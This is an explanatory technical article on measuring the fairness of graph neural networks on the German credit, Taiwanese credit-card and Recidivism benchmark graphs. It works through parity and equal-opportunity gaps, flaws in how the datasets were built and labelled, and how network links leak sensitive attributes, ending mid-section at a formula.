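# Fairness of graph neural networks on credit, loan and criminal-justice data

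## How a graph neural network scores a borrower or a defendant

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that predicts something about an item from the item's own record and the records of other items linked to it. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) surveys its uses in twelve fields, including drug discovery, traffic forecasting and fraud detection. In lending, each item is a person. The model uses the income and payment history of an applicant, and of everyone linked to the applicant in the data, to estimate whether the applicant will repay. Two applicants with identical records can therefore get different scores if they are linked to different people. The same is true of defendants when a GNN predicts whether they would commit a crime if released on bail.

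The links matter for fairness because people of the same age, race or region are often linked, so the neighbours' records can carry information about a person's group. Most experiments on credit and criminal justice use three graphs, which cover German bank clients, US defendants and credit-card holders. *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning* (Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik, 2021) introduced these graphs, along with a method for making graph neural networks fairer.

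### Message passing

Each node in the graph is one person's record, and edges link some pairs of records. Each node has a list of numbers called features, such as the size of the loan or the number of past offences, and a label, which is the outcome to predict, coded 1 or 0. For a loan, 1 can mean "repays" and 0 "defaults". Training adjusts the model's weights until its predictions fit the labels of some of the nodes. The model then predicts the labels of the others.

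What separates a GNN from other models is message passing, the step in which each node collects and combines its neighbours' feature vectors. Write $h_v^{(k)}$ for the vector that stands for person $v$ after $k$ rounds, with $h_v^{(0)}$ being the person's features, and $N(v)$ for the set of $v$'s neighbours. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, write one round, or layer, as two operations:

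$$a_v^{(k)} = \text{AGGREGATE}\big(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\big), \qquad h_v^{(k)} = \text{COMBINE}\big(h_v^{(k-1)},\, a_v^{(k)}\big)$$

The first operation combines the neighbours' vectors into one. Neighbours have no natural order, so this operation must give the same result in any order, such as a sum, mean or maximum. The second operation merges the combined vector with the person's own. After the last layer, a classifier turns the person's vector into a score, and a cut-off turns the score into a yes or no.

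One common choice does both operations at once by averaging the person and the neighbours together:

$$h_v^{(k)} = \sigma\big(W \cdot \text{MEAN}\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v) \cup \{v\}\}\big)$$

$W$ is a matrix of weights set by training, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

### Six applicants

Suppose a lender scores six loan applicants. A, B and C belong to group 0, and D, E and F to group 1. Each has one feature, a repayment-history mark from 0 to 10. The links are A–B, B–C, D–E and E–F. For simplicity, $W$ is 1, so a layer only takes an average. The lender approves every score of 5 or above. The model has no access to the group.

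| Applicant | Group | Own mark | Will repay? | One layer | One layer, with link A–C | One layer, with link A–E | Two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 8 | yes | 7.00 | 5.67 | 6.00 | 6.33 |
| B | 0 | 6 | yes | 5.67 | 5.67 | 5.67 | 5.72 |
| C | 0 | 3 | no | 4.50 | 5.67 | 4.50 | 5.08 |
| D | 1 | 7 | yes | 5.50 | 5.50 | 5.50 | 4.92 |
| E | 1 | 4 | yes | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.25 | 4.28 |
| F | 1 | 2 | no | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.67 |

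With the original four links, C's only neighbour is B, so C scores (3 + 6) / 2 = 4.5 and the lender refuses. Adding a link between A and C raises C's score to (3 + 6 + 8) / 3 = 5.67, and the lender approves, although C's own record hasn't changed and C will still default. A's score drops from 7 to 5.67, which is still enough for approval. If the extra link runs between A and E instead, it connects the two groups and changes E's prediction instead of C's, because E now scores (4 + 7 + 2 + 8) / 4 = 5.25.

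A second layer averages the output of the first, so each score now depends on people two steps away. On the original links, C's score rises to 5.08 and D's falls to 4.92. The lender therefore approves C, who has one of the worst marks of the six, and refuses D, who has the second-best. It approves everyone in group 0 and nobody in group 1. Training would fit the weights to the labels, and a model with a separate weight for the person's own record could keep D above the line, so swings this large are specific to this example. Two layers is a realistic depth, however. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) reports its best results with two or three layers, while Agarwal and colleagues used one.

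### Three kinds of GNN, and a model without the graph

Papers on fairness mostly test three GNNs. One of them, Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN), blends a person's vector with the neighbours' vectors much as the example does. It divides each neighbour's contribution by the square root of the product of the person's and the neighbour's link counts, rather than taking a plain mean, so a neighbour with many links counts for less.

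GraphSAGE, introduced in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec, 2017), aggregates the vectors of a fixed-size random sample of a person's neighbours. It then concatenates the result with the person's own vector instead of mixing the two, so it can weight them differently. It can also score people who were absent from the training data, which a lender with new applicants every day would need.

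Xu and colleagues designed the graph isomorphism network (GIN), which adds up the neighbours' vectors and passes the total, together with the person's own vector, through a small neural network. Unlike a mean, which keeps only proportions, a sum distinguishes two good and two bad neighbours from one of each. Proportions alone still matter for fairness, because if a feature is higher on average in one group than in the other, its mean over a person's neighbours will tend to reflect the mix of groups around that person.

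The usual baseline is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that predicts from each person's features and ignores the graph. Kipf and Welling obtained one by deleting the graph term from their GCN, so comparing the two isolates what the links contribute. In the example, the equivalent baseline applies the cut-off of 5 directly to the applicants' own marks. It approves A, B and D, the same applicants that one layer on the original links approves.

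Researchers usually measure how well a model predicts with F1 and AUROC, and Bahi gives the standard formulas. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of approved applicants who repay) and recall (the share of repaying applicants whom the model approves). AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen repayer scores higher than a randomly chosen defaulter, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With one layer on the original links, F1 is 0.86 and AUROC is 0.875. The only ranking error is that E, who will repay, scores below C, who will not. Ranking the applicants by their own marks produces no errors. Most papers multiply both F1 and AUROC by 100.

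### The two group gaps

The sensitive attribute, written $s$, is the characteristic on which outcomes should not depend: gender in the German graph, race in the graph of defendants, age group in the credit-card graph. Write $\hat{y}$ for the prediction and $y$ for the true label. Let $r_g = P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=g)$ be the rate of positive predictions in group $g$. The statistical parity gap is the difference between the two groups' rates:

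$$\Delta_{SP} = |r_0 - r_1|$$

The equal opportunity gap is the same difference, counted only among people whose true label is positive. If $t_g$ is the rate of positive predictions among those people in group $g$, then

$$\Delta_{EO} = |t_0 - t_1|$$

With one layer on the original links, the lender approves two of three applicants in group 0 and one of three in group 1, a parity gap of 33.3 percentage points. Among applicants who will repay, it approves both A and B in group 0 but only D in group 1, rejecting E, which gives an equal opportunity gap of 50 percentage points.

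| Model | Approved, group 0 | Approved, group 1 | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own mark only | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 33.3 | 50 |
| One layer | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 33.3 | 50 |
| One layer, with link A–C | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 66.7 | 50 |
| One layer, with link A–E | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Two layers | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 100 | 100 |

One gap can change without the other. The link between A and C doubles the parity gap but does not change the equal opportunity gap, because the extra loan goes to someone who will default, and the equal opportunity gap is calculated only from applicants who will repay.

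Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* because they saw two problems with statistical parity. First, a lender can satisfy parity by approving well-qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the approval rates match. Second, when the groups repay at different rates, even a perfect model violates parity. If E were going to default, for example, the true repayment rates would be two in three and one in three. A perfect model would then have a parity gap of 33.3 points, which the lender could close only by deliberately making a wrong decision. A perfect model always has an equal opportunity gap of zero.

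Both gaps also depend on the cut-off. If the lender in the one-layer case approved scores of 4 and above, C and E would both get loans, the parity gap would stay at 33.3 and the equal opportunity gap would fall to zero. Because both gaps are absolute values, they don't show which group came off worse. They also don't show how a difference arose. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious" because they depend only on the predictions, the labels and the group memberships, so a refusal that came from a person's own record counts the same as one that came from a neighbour's. Counterfactual fairness instead tests whether one person's prediction would change if that person's sensitive attribute were different.

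### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

A graph neural network can treat groups differently even without gender, race or age among its inputs. In the six-applicant example, the model used only repayment marks and links, but with two layers it approved everyone in one group and refused everyone in the other.

Hardt and colleagues reject "fairness through unawareness", which means deleting the sensitive feature, because the remaining features together often predict it. This problem arises even in data without a graph, and a graph adds another way for a model to pick up group membership. *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens. When most edges join people of the same group, each layer averages a person mainly with members of that group, and the resulting vectors come to encode membership even though no input recorded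 it.

In *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained a GCN on all the features, then again after masking the sensitive attribute and the three other features most strongly correlated with it. Masking reduced the parity gap on the German graph from 35.17 points to 11.39, with almost no loss in AUROC, but on the credit-card graph it reduced the gap only from 12.86 to 12.00. Different repayment rates between groups could explain some of the remaining gap, but the equal opportunity gap also stayed above 9 points on both graphs.

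Most of the remaining gap seems to have come from the other columns of people's own records, and the links were probably not the main cause. An MLP, which does not use the links, still had parity gaps of 8.25 and 11.50 points with the same four features masked. Removing the obvious proxies narrows the gap a lot on one dataset and hardly at all on another, with or without a graph.

### Observed ties and computed similarity

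The edges in a graph come from two different sources. Some are recorded connections between people or things. Kipf and Welling used citations between scientific papers. *Say No to the Discrimination* (Dai and Wang, 2020) used friendships on Pokec, a Slovak social network, and Twitter relationships among basketball players. In its larger Pokec sample, 95% of friendships were between people from the same region, compared with about 54% expected if friendship did not depend on region.

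Researchers compute other edges by measuring how similar two records are and connecting them if the similarity passes a threshold. All three graphs that Agarwal and colleagues released are similarity graphs of this type. In the German graph, neighbours are bank clients with similar accounts, and they may never have met.

Kipf and Welling expected their method to work best where the edges hold information that the features lack, as citations do. A similarity graph is calculated from the features, so it adds no information, although averaging over similar records may still steady a model's predictions. Published results fit that expectation. On the Cora citation network, deleting the graph cut Kipf and Welling's accuracy from 81.5% to 55.1%. On the larger Pokec sample, Dai and Wang measured an AUROC of 77.2 for a GCN and 71.3 for an MLP. On the German graph, Wang and colleagues measured 74.11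 for the GCN and 71.98 for the MLP, but on the credit-card graph the GCN did slightly worse than the MLP, at 73.86 against 74.46. Scarce labels explain part of the contrast, since Kipf and Welling trained on only 20 labelled papers per class and a graph helps most when labels are few.

A change in a person's circumstances also affects the two kinds of edge differently. A raise doesn't change who a borrower's friends are, so friendship edges stay the same. In a similarity graph, the raise changes the record used to compute the edges, and recomputing them may give the borrower different neighbours.

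## The German, Recidivism and Credit graphs and where they came from

All three graphs began as ordinary tables with one row per person, and Agarwal and colleagues computed the links between people. They call the graphs "real-world" datasets in their paper's code notes, but *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* (2024) calls them "semi-synthetic" because the links between the real people were constructed. It also questions whether the graphs suit research on fair graph learning, since MLPs predict about as well on them as graph neural networks and are no less fair.

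| | German | Recidivism (or "Bail") | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 1,000 | 18,876 | 30,000 |
| Features | 27 | 18 | 13 |
| Similarity needed for a link | 80% of the maximum | 60% of the maximum | 70% of the maximum |
| Edges | 22,242 | 321,308 | 1,436,858 |
| Average degree | 44.48 ± 26.51 | 34.04 ± 46.65 | 95.79 ± 85.88 |
| Label | Good or bad credit risk | Bail or no bail | Default or no default |
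| Sensitive attribute | Gender | Race (Black or White) | Age (25 and under, or over 25) |

Agarwal and colleagues published these figures. A person's degree is their number of links, and the number after ± is the standard deviation. In the Recidivism graph, the standard deviation is larger than the average degree, so a minority of people must have far more links than the rest.

### The rule for linking two people

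To decide who is linked to whom, Agarwal and colleagues measured the Minkowski distance between two people's features and converted it into a similarity between 0 and 1:

$$d(x_u, x_v) = \Big(\sum_i |x_{ui} - x_{vi}|^p\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad \text{sim}(u,v) = \frac{1}{1 + d(x_u, x_v)}$$

Here $x_{ui}$ is person $u$'s value on feature $i$. With $p = 2$, this is the ordinary straight-line distance. Two people with identical records have a similarity of 1, which falls towards 0 as their records diverge. The rule links two people if their similarity is at least a set percentage of the maximum similarity, and the table gives that percentage.

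The published description fits two readings of "maximum". It could mean the highest similarity between any two people in the dataset. If two people have identical records, that maximum is 1, and the German rule links only people whose distance is 0.25 or less, because 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. Someone with an unusual record would then have no neighbours. "Maximum" could also mean each person's own highest similarity to anyone else. In that case everyone has at least one neighbour, and a client whose closest match is at a distance of 10 is linked to everyone within a distance of 12.75.

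The paper also doesn't give the value of $p$, or state whether the researchers put the features on a common scale or whether those features included the sensitive attribute. These details can determine how far the graph separates the groups. Suppose two German clients have loans that differ by 100 marks and match on every other feature except possibly gender. If the calculation uses the raw numbers, with gender coded 0 or 1 and $p = 2$, their distance is 100 when they have the same gender and 100.005 when they don't, so gender has almost no influence on the links.

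Now suppose every feature is rescaled from 0 to 1, and loan amounts span 10,000 marks. The distance is 0.01 for clients of the same gender and slightly over 1 for clients of different genders. With a cut-off of 0.25, the rule could never link a man to a woman. The same formula can therefore produce a graph that nearly ignores gender or one that completely separates men from women.

Agarwal and colleagues list demographics among the features they compared to build the Recidivism graph, so race may have influenced its links directly. They mention only credit accounts for the German graph, and only spending and payment patterns for the Credit graph. Even if they left gender and age out of the comparison, features that correlate with them could still link people in the same group.

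### German: bank loans from the 1970s

The German graph is based on the Statlog German credit data, a table that researchers have long used to test credit-scoring methods. For years the table circulated without background information and with serious errors in the descriptions of its codes. A corrected version, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), supplies some of the missing history, and a 2019 report by Ulrike Grömping documents the coding. The table describes 1,000 loans from 1973 to 1975, with amounts in Deutsche marks. One of its 20 predictor variables is whether the borrower had a telephone landline.

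Of the 1,000 borrowers, 700 kept to their contracts and 300 did not. This share of bad loans is much higher than the bank's actual share, because bad loans were deliberately oversampled. The sample also contains only loans that the bank granted, so it can't show how the people it refused would have repaid.

Oversampling affects the two group gaps differently. A group's approval rate is a weighted average of the rate among its good borrowers and the rate among its bad ones:

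$$P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s) = P(\hat{y}=1 \mid y=1, s)\,P(y=1 \mid s) + P(\hat{y}=1 \mid y=0, s)\,P(y=0 \mid s)$$

Suppose a model approves 90% of good borrowers and 40% of bad ones in each of two groups, and that 20% of the sampled loans in the first group and 40% in the second are bad. The model then approves 80% of the first group and 70% of the second, a parity gap of 10 points. If the sample has six times as many bad loans per good loan as the bank's actual lending, the true shares of bad loans are 4% and 10%, the approval rates are 88% and 85%, and the gap is only 3 points. The equal opportunity gap is zero in both cases because it depends only on good borrowers. A parity gap on the German graph is therefore a poor guide to the gap the same model would produce among the bank's actual customers.

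Because 70% of the loans are good, F1 also has a misleadingly high baseline. A lender that approves everyone has a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 82.4 out of 100, higher than the 80.05 Agarwal and colleagues measured for a GCN. Approving everyone also makes both group gaps zero. A debiasing method can therefore appear to remove unfairness without lowering F1 just by approving nearly everyone, although AUROC can reveal that a model no longer ranks borrowers well.

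A more basic problem is that the table does not distinguish men from women. The original data combine sex and marital status in one variable, and one code covers both single men and non-single women. No code clearly covers widows. According to UCI's corrected description, "sex cannot be recovered from the variable".

Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless list gender, divided into male and female, as the German graph's sensitive attribute. This column can only come from the older, mistaken reading of the codes. Whichever gender it assigns to the shared code, it misclassifies some people. The largest parity gap they report for any of the three graphs, 41.94 points for a GCN on the German graph, is therefore between two groups of records that do not correspond to men and women. Researchers can still use the column to test whether a method shrinks a gap between two groups, but the results do not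 show how a model treats women who apply for loans.

The loan amounts are also a problem for the links. Someone transformed the amounts in the table in a way that kept their order but changed their values, and no record of the transformation survives. This wouldn't affect a model that uses only the order of the amounts. But a similarity graph depends on how far apart the values are, so the transformation may have changed who is linked to whom.

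### Credit: Taiwanese cardholders and conflicting edge counts

The Credit graph describes 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card holders. I-Cheng Yeh and Che-hui Lien used the data in 2009 to compare methods of predicting default. Agarwal and colleagues built the graph from a processed version that Berk Ustun and colleagues had used in a 2019 paper. Its features include education, age, credit history and measures derived from spending and payments.

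Everyone in the data already has a credit card, so a model trained on this graph predicts which existing customers will default on their next payment. A bank could use these predictions to adjust credit limits, but they don't directly show who should get a card.

The sensitive attribute splits the cardholders at age 25. A 26-year-old and a 70-year-old are in the same group, so researchers can use the graph to test whether a model treats the youngest adults differently from everyone else, but not whether it disadvantages older people. Researchers now reduce age to two groups in other data too. *Reproducibility study of FairAC* (de Jong, Meijer and colleagues, 2024), which tested a method for filling in missing features fairly, divided users of the social network Pokec at age 21.

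Papers that use the Credit graph don't all use the same edges. *Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Graph Counterfactual without Sensitive Attributes* (2024) lists nearly the same number as Agarwal and colleagues, but *FUGNN* (2024) lists about a seventh as many, and *Rethinking Fair Graph Neural Networks from Re-balancing* (ZhixunLEE, 2024) lists even fewer. The table also shows the average number of edges per cardholder, which is twice the number of edges divided by 30,000.

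| Source | Recidivism edges | Credit edges | Links per cardholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | 321,308 | 1,436,858 | 95.8 |
| *Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Graph Counterfactual without Sensitive Attributes* | 311,870 | 1,421,858 | 94.8 |
| *FUGNN* | 403,977 | 200,526 | 13.4 |
| ZhixunLEE | 321,308 | 152,377 | 10.2 |

The small differences between the top two rows probably come from counting each person as their own neighbour. The matrix that stores a graph has two entries for a link between two people but only one for a self-link, so halving the number of entries to count edges adds half an edge per person. The two rows differ by 9,438 edges for Recidivism and 15,000 for Credit, exactly half the number of people in each graph. If the German count also includes self-links, that graph has 21,742 edges between different people instead of 22,242.

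Self-links can't explain why other papers report over a million fewer edges for Credit. A stricter similarity threshold would produce a sparser graph, and computing the distance from different features could too. Copying may also play a part, because researchers often build on one another's code and could easily pass on a changed edge file without noticing. de Jong and colleagues adapted their German and Recidivism preprocessing from the PyGDebias software library, and ZhixunLEE built on the code of Wang and colleagues.

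The difference is large enough to affect results. If a layer takes a plain average over a cardholder and all their neighbours, the cardholder's own record makes up about 1% of the result with 95 neighbours and about 9% with 10. Two papers may therefore report different group gaps for the same method on "the Credit graph" because the method averaged over different neighbours. Their numbers are safely comparable only if the edge files match. The same applies to the Recidivism graph, for which *FUGNN* lists about 83,000 more edges than Agarwal and colleagues do.

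### Recidivism: bailed defendants or released prisoners?

Agarwal and colleagues describe the 18,876 people in the Recidivism graph as defendants whom US state courts released on bail between 1990 and 2009. Their project page still gives this description, and later papers repeat it. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2015 article by Kareem Jordan and Tina Freiburger as the source, but the article's title concerns the effect of race on sentencing, not bail.

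An earlier paper, *Beyond Individualized Recourse* (2020), gives a different origin for a dataset of exactly the same size. It introduced a method for explaining how people could change a model's decision about them, and tested it on 18,876 defendants from "an anonymous county". Harvard University's catalogue entry *Bail decisions dataset* (2024) repeats this origin. If these are the same data, they can't have come from both a single county and several state courts, so at least one account is wrong.

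Researchers also disagree about what the label means. Agarwal and colleagues define it in one place as whether a defendant is likely to commit a violent crime if released, and in another as whether the crime would be "violent or nonviolent". According to *Mitigating Bias in Graph Hyperdimensional Computing* (2025), it records whether the defendant re-offended while on release. ZhixunLEE calls it a "bail decision". That can't be right if everyone in the data got bail, as the usual description says, because the label would then be the same for all of them.

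A much older study is a more convincing source. *Predicting Recidivism in North Carolina, 1978 and 1980* (Schmidt and Witte, 1988) describes two groups of people leaving the state's prisons. The Inter-university Consortium for Political and Social Research, a US data archive, distributes the data as study 8987. Its two files have 9,327 and 9,549 records, exactly 18,876 in total. Each record has 19 variables, matching the graph's 18 features plus a label.

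| | Agarwal and colleagues' description | Schmidt and Witte's codebook |
|---|---|---|
| People | Defendants released on bail | Prisoners released from a sentence |
| Place | Several US state courts | North Carolina |
| Release dates | 1990–2009 | July 1977–June 1978 and July 1979–June 1980 |
| Records | 18,876 | 9,327 + 9,549 = 18,876 |
| Columns | 18 features and a label | 19 variables |
| Race | Black or White | Black or everyone else |
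| Outcome | Likely or unlikely to commit a crime if released | Returned or did not return to a North Carolina prison |

The match is an inference, since Agarwal and colleagues don't cite the North Carolina study. But two unrelated datasets are very unlikely to share both a number as specific as 18,876 and the same number of columns. Both also divide people into two racial groups, and the name "Recidivism" suits the North Carolina data better than "Bail" does. The conflicting accounts of the bail data further weaken the official description.

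If the match is correct, the graph has nothing to do with bail. Bail decisions concern people awaiting trial, many of whom have never been to prison. Everyone in the North Carolina data had just left prison, and the features include the time they served and how many prison rules they broke. The results might be relevant to parole or support after release in one state more than 40 years ago, but they can't be assumed to hold for defendants awaiting trial.

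The label would also be narrower than "committed a crime", because Schmidt and Witte recorded whether each person had returned to a North Carolina prison by April 1984. Someone who committed a crime without being caught, received a sentence other than prison, or went to prison in another state would not count as a recidivist. The researchers followed the earlier group for 70 to 81 months and the later one for 46 to 57, so people in the later group had about two years less in which to return.

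Schmidt and Witte coded a return to prison as 1. If the graph keeps that coding, a positive prediction is bad for the person, unlike the approval of a loan. The equal opportunity gap would then compare how often the model correctly predicts a return for Black people who returned and for others who returned. It would leave out people who stayed out of prison but were wrongly predicted to return, even though they could lose their freedom because of that error.

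The racial groups would need a different name too. The codebook's WHITE variable is 0 for Black people and 1 for everyone else, including Native American, Hispanic and Asian prisoners. Schmidt and Witte note that there were only a few prisoners in these other groups, so this probably has little effect on the overall gaps, but the graph could not show whether a model was unfair to any of them.

Missing data would be a bigger problem. In the two files together, 8,519 records (45%) lack at least one variable that Schmidt and Witte used in their analysis. They kept these records separate and fitted and tested their models on the other 10,357. A graph with 18,876 nodes includes the incomplete records too.

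Some missing values in the data look like real ones. For everyone with an incomplete record, the variables for alcohol problems and hard-drug use are 0, which also means "no problem". A missing number of previous prison terms is recorded as −9, and missing schooling as 0 years. Unless Agarwal and colleagues replaced these values, a model would treat −9 as a real count, lower than zero prison terms. The placeholders could also affect the graph's links, because two people with missing data would look alike on those features even if they had little in common.

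The most serious consequence would be that one feature nearly reveals whether a person returned to prison. This feature, TIME, records how many months passed before the return. For people who never returned it has no meaning, and the files usually contain 0. A model could therefore predict a return whenever TIME is above 0 and be right in most cases. The exceptions are people who returned within about two weeks, whose TIME rounds down to 0, and a few non-returners whose TIME is the length of the follow-up period. A model could recognise many of these non-returners because another variable, FOLLOW, contains that length.

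If the columns match, the graph's 18 features would have to be the 19 variables minus the label, which would include both TIME and FILE. FILE records whether Schmidt and Witte put a person in their analysis, validation or missing-data sample. A court or parole board could not know either variable at the time of release.

The published accuracy fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The five GNNs that Agarwal and colleagues tested had AUROCs of 81.3 to 91.3 on the Recidivism graph, compared with 68.0 to 75.2 on the other two. GraphSAGE, which keeps a person's own record separate from the neighbours' average, did best on Recidivism, as one would expect if the answer were in that record and averaging blurred it. The links could also contain part of the answer. If TIME was among the features used to calculate distance, people who returned after a similar number of months would tend to be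 neighbours, and so would people who never returned. Retraining the models without TIME, on links computed without it, would show how much of their accuracy depends on it.

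## How network links can reveal a sensitive attribute

When a bank's records still give gender away after it has deleted the gender column, researchers call this leakage. A sensitive attribute $s$ leaks through some data $Z$ if knowing $Z$ changes the odds that a person belongs to a group:

$$P(s=1 \mid Z) \neq P(s=1) \quad \text{for some value of } Z$$

$Z$ can be the graph (the links and the remaining features), the representation (the vector a GNN computes for each person), or the final prediction. Once training has fixed the weights, the model computes the vectors from the graph and the predictions from the vectors. Neither step can add information about $s$, so the vectors reveal no more about it than the graph does, and the predictions no more than the vectors. A person's vector can still reveal more than that person's own record, because the GNN also uses the neighbours' records to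 compute it.

For a yes-or-no prediction, leakage and a statistical parity gap are the same thing. A lender's decision helps in guessing an applicant's group only if the lender approves the two groups at different rates. The score behind the decision can leak group membership even when the decision doesn't, for example if approved applicants score about 0.9 in one group and 0.7 in the other.

### Leakage without unfairness, and the reverse

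A GNN could give each defendant a vector of two numbers. The first predicts reoffending and has the same distribution among Black and White defendants. The second is 1 for Black defendants and 0 for White defendants, but the classifier gives it a weight of zero. Anyone who obtains the vectors can tell each defendant's race, even though race affects no decision and the parity gap is zero.

Suppose a lender's vectors contain nothing about race. There are 100 applicants in each of two racial groups, and 80 would repay in group 0 and 40 in group 1. The model approves everyone with a certain feature, which half of each group has. All 50 people with the feature in group 0 would repay, compared with 40 of the 50 in group 1.

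| | Would repay | Approved | Approved and would repay | Share of repayers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 80 | 50 | 50 | 62.5% |
| Group 1 | 40 | 50 | 40 | 100% |

The parity gap is zero, but the equal opportunity gap is 37.5 percentage points because the lender rejects 30 good borrowers in group 0 and none in group 1. Removing all leakage from the vectors guarantees equal approval rates, apart from random variation, but not equal treatment of people who would repay.

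### Same-group links compared with chance

One sign that links leak an attribute is high sensitive homophily, the share of edges that join people with the same sensitive attribute:

$$H_s = \frac{\text{number of edges with } s_u = s_v}{\text{number of edges}}$$

Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-aware Message Passing for Graph Neural Networks*, report that the share of edges linking people in the same group is 0.81 for German, 0.97 for Credit and 0.52 for Recidivism. They describe all three graphs as homophilous enough for message passing to worsen unfairness. But these values mean little without a baseline. If a fraction $p$ of people belong to group 1 and links are independent of the attribute, the expected share of same-group edges is $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is 0.5 for two equal groups.

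*Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* contains the numbers for a proper comparison. It gives the size of each group and sorts the edges into ten types by the group and true label of the people at each end. Three types lie within each group: edges between two people with label 0, between two with label 1, and between one of each. (The published key misdescribes the last type for group 1 as a cross-group edge, which would count one type twice and omit another.)

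| | German | Credit | Recidivism |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in group 0 | 690 | 27,315 | 9,317 |
| People in group 1 | 310 | 2,685 | 9,559 |
| Edges within group 0 | 5.9 + 30.8 + 24.6 = 61.3% | 4.5 + 64.7 + 23.8 = 93.0% | 11.6 + 6.9 + 5.8 = 24.3% |
| Edges within group 1 | 3.0 + 7.6 + 8.5 = 19.1% | 0.3 + 1.6 + 0.9 = 2.8% | 17.2 + 4.9 + 5.8 = 27.9% |
| All same-group edges | 80.4% | 95.8% | 52.2% |
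| Expected by chance | 0.690² + 0.310² = 57.2% | 0.911² + 0.089² = 83.7% | 0.494² + 0.506² = 50.0% |

In the Recidivism graph, direct links reveal almost nothing about race. In the German graph, only 19.6% of edges connect people of different recorded genders, less than half the 42.8% expected by chance. Credit has the highest homophily, mostly because 91% of its cardholders are in the older group.

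The pattern is clearer in the smaller groups. Younger cardholders make up only 9% of the total, but 58% of their links lead to other younger cardholders. This share is 2 × 2.8 / (2 × 2.8 + 4.0), because an edge within a group has two ends there and a cross-group edge has one. In the German graph, 66% of the smaller group's links stay within the group, compared with 31% by chance. Younger cardholders also average about 51 links, while older ones average 99, so the number of links is also a clue to age. Allowing for this difference raises the share of same-group edges expected by chance in the Credit graph to about 91%, still below the actual 96%.

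In the German graph, 58.6% of edges join people with the same true label, against 58.0% expected by chance, so the links carry almost no information about who repays, although they do carry information about recorded gender. The Recidivism graph's links follow the true labels much more closely, with 77.5% of edges joining people with the same label, against 53.1% expected by chance. This fits the suspicion that its links come partly from a feature that nearly reveals the outcome.

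*Unlearning Algorithmic Biases over Graphs* (Kose, Mateos and Shen, 2025) gives a conflicting count for the German graph, with 22,992 same-group edges out of 44,484, or 51.7%, which is below chance. Its totals appear to count each edge in both directions and include a link from each person to themselves. Without the self-links, its Recidivism figure is exactly 52.2%, but its German figure falls to 50.6%. The 80% figure is more likely to be right because Zhu and colleagues report nearly the same number, although two of them also worked on the dataset paper, so the sources aren't fully independent. Kose and colleagues also write that same-group edges far outnumber the others in all their networks, which isn't true of their own German count.

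For Credit, Kose and colleagues used one of the sparser versions of the graph. Once self-links are removed, about 88% of its edges connect people in the same age group, compared with 96% in the denser version. How much the links reveal about age therefore depends on which edge file a researcher uses.

### Similar friends of friends

Links can reveal a sensitive attribute even when sensitive homophily is at chance level. Kristen Altenburger and Johan Ugander described how in a 2018 paper on social networks. Some people strongly prefer friends of one gender, whatever their own gender is. Two friends of such a person are likely to have the same gender, even if neither is likely to share that person's gender. Altenburger and Ugander call this variation in preferences monophily.

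In a network of four women, four men and four connectors, one male and one female connector are each friends with all four women, and the other male and female connector are each friends with all four men. Of the 16 friendships, 8 join people of the same gender, which is the 50% expected by chance. Each of the eight people who aren't connectors has one male and one female friend, so their friends' genders don't reveal their own. But going two steps from any of these eight always leads to someone of the same gender.

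A one-layer GNN would not capture this pattern. In a two-layer GNN, the first layer gives each connector the average of their friends' records, and those friends are all of one gender. The second layer passes that average back to the friends. If women's and men's records differ, each person's vector then contains a clue to their gender.

The edge shares above count only direct links, so they can't rule out this kind of leakage in the Recidivism graph. But it is less likely in a similarity graph than in a friendship network. Two people whose records are both close to a third person's can't be very far from each other, and there are no personal preferences that could link the third person to two people who both differ from them.

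### Training a classifier to recover the attribute

Homophily describes only the links. To measure leakage from links and features together, researchers train a classifier to predict the sensitive attribute, giving it the attribute for some people and testing it on the rest. Its accuracy must also be compared with a baseline. Guessing "older" for every cardholder in the Credit graph is right 91% of the time, so 91% accuracy is no evidence of leakage. Poor accuracy doesn't prove that nothing leaks, since a better classifier might succeed.

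Song and Palanisamy (2024), in *MAPPING*, used this test alongside a statistic called distance correlation. Ordinary correlation can miss a dependence. If two people in group 0 both have a mark of 5, and two in group 1 have marks of 0 and 10, the group averages are equal and the correlation is zero, yet the mark reveals the group. Distance correlation instead compares pairs of people, and asks whether those who differ more on the features also tend to differ on the attribute:

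$$\mathcal{V}^2(X,S) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k,l} A_{kl}B_{kl}, \qquad \mathcal{R}^2(X,S) = \frac{\mathcal{V}^2(X,S)}{\sqrt{\mathcal{V}^2(X,X)\,\mathcal{V}^2(S,S)}}$$

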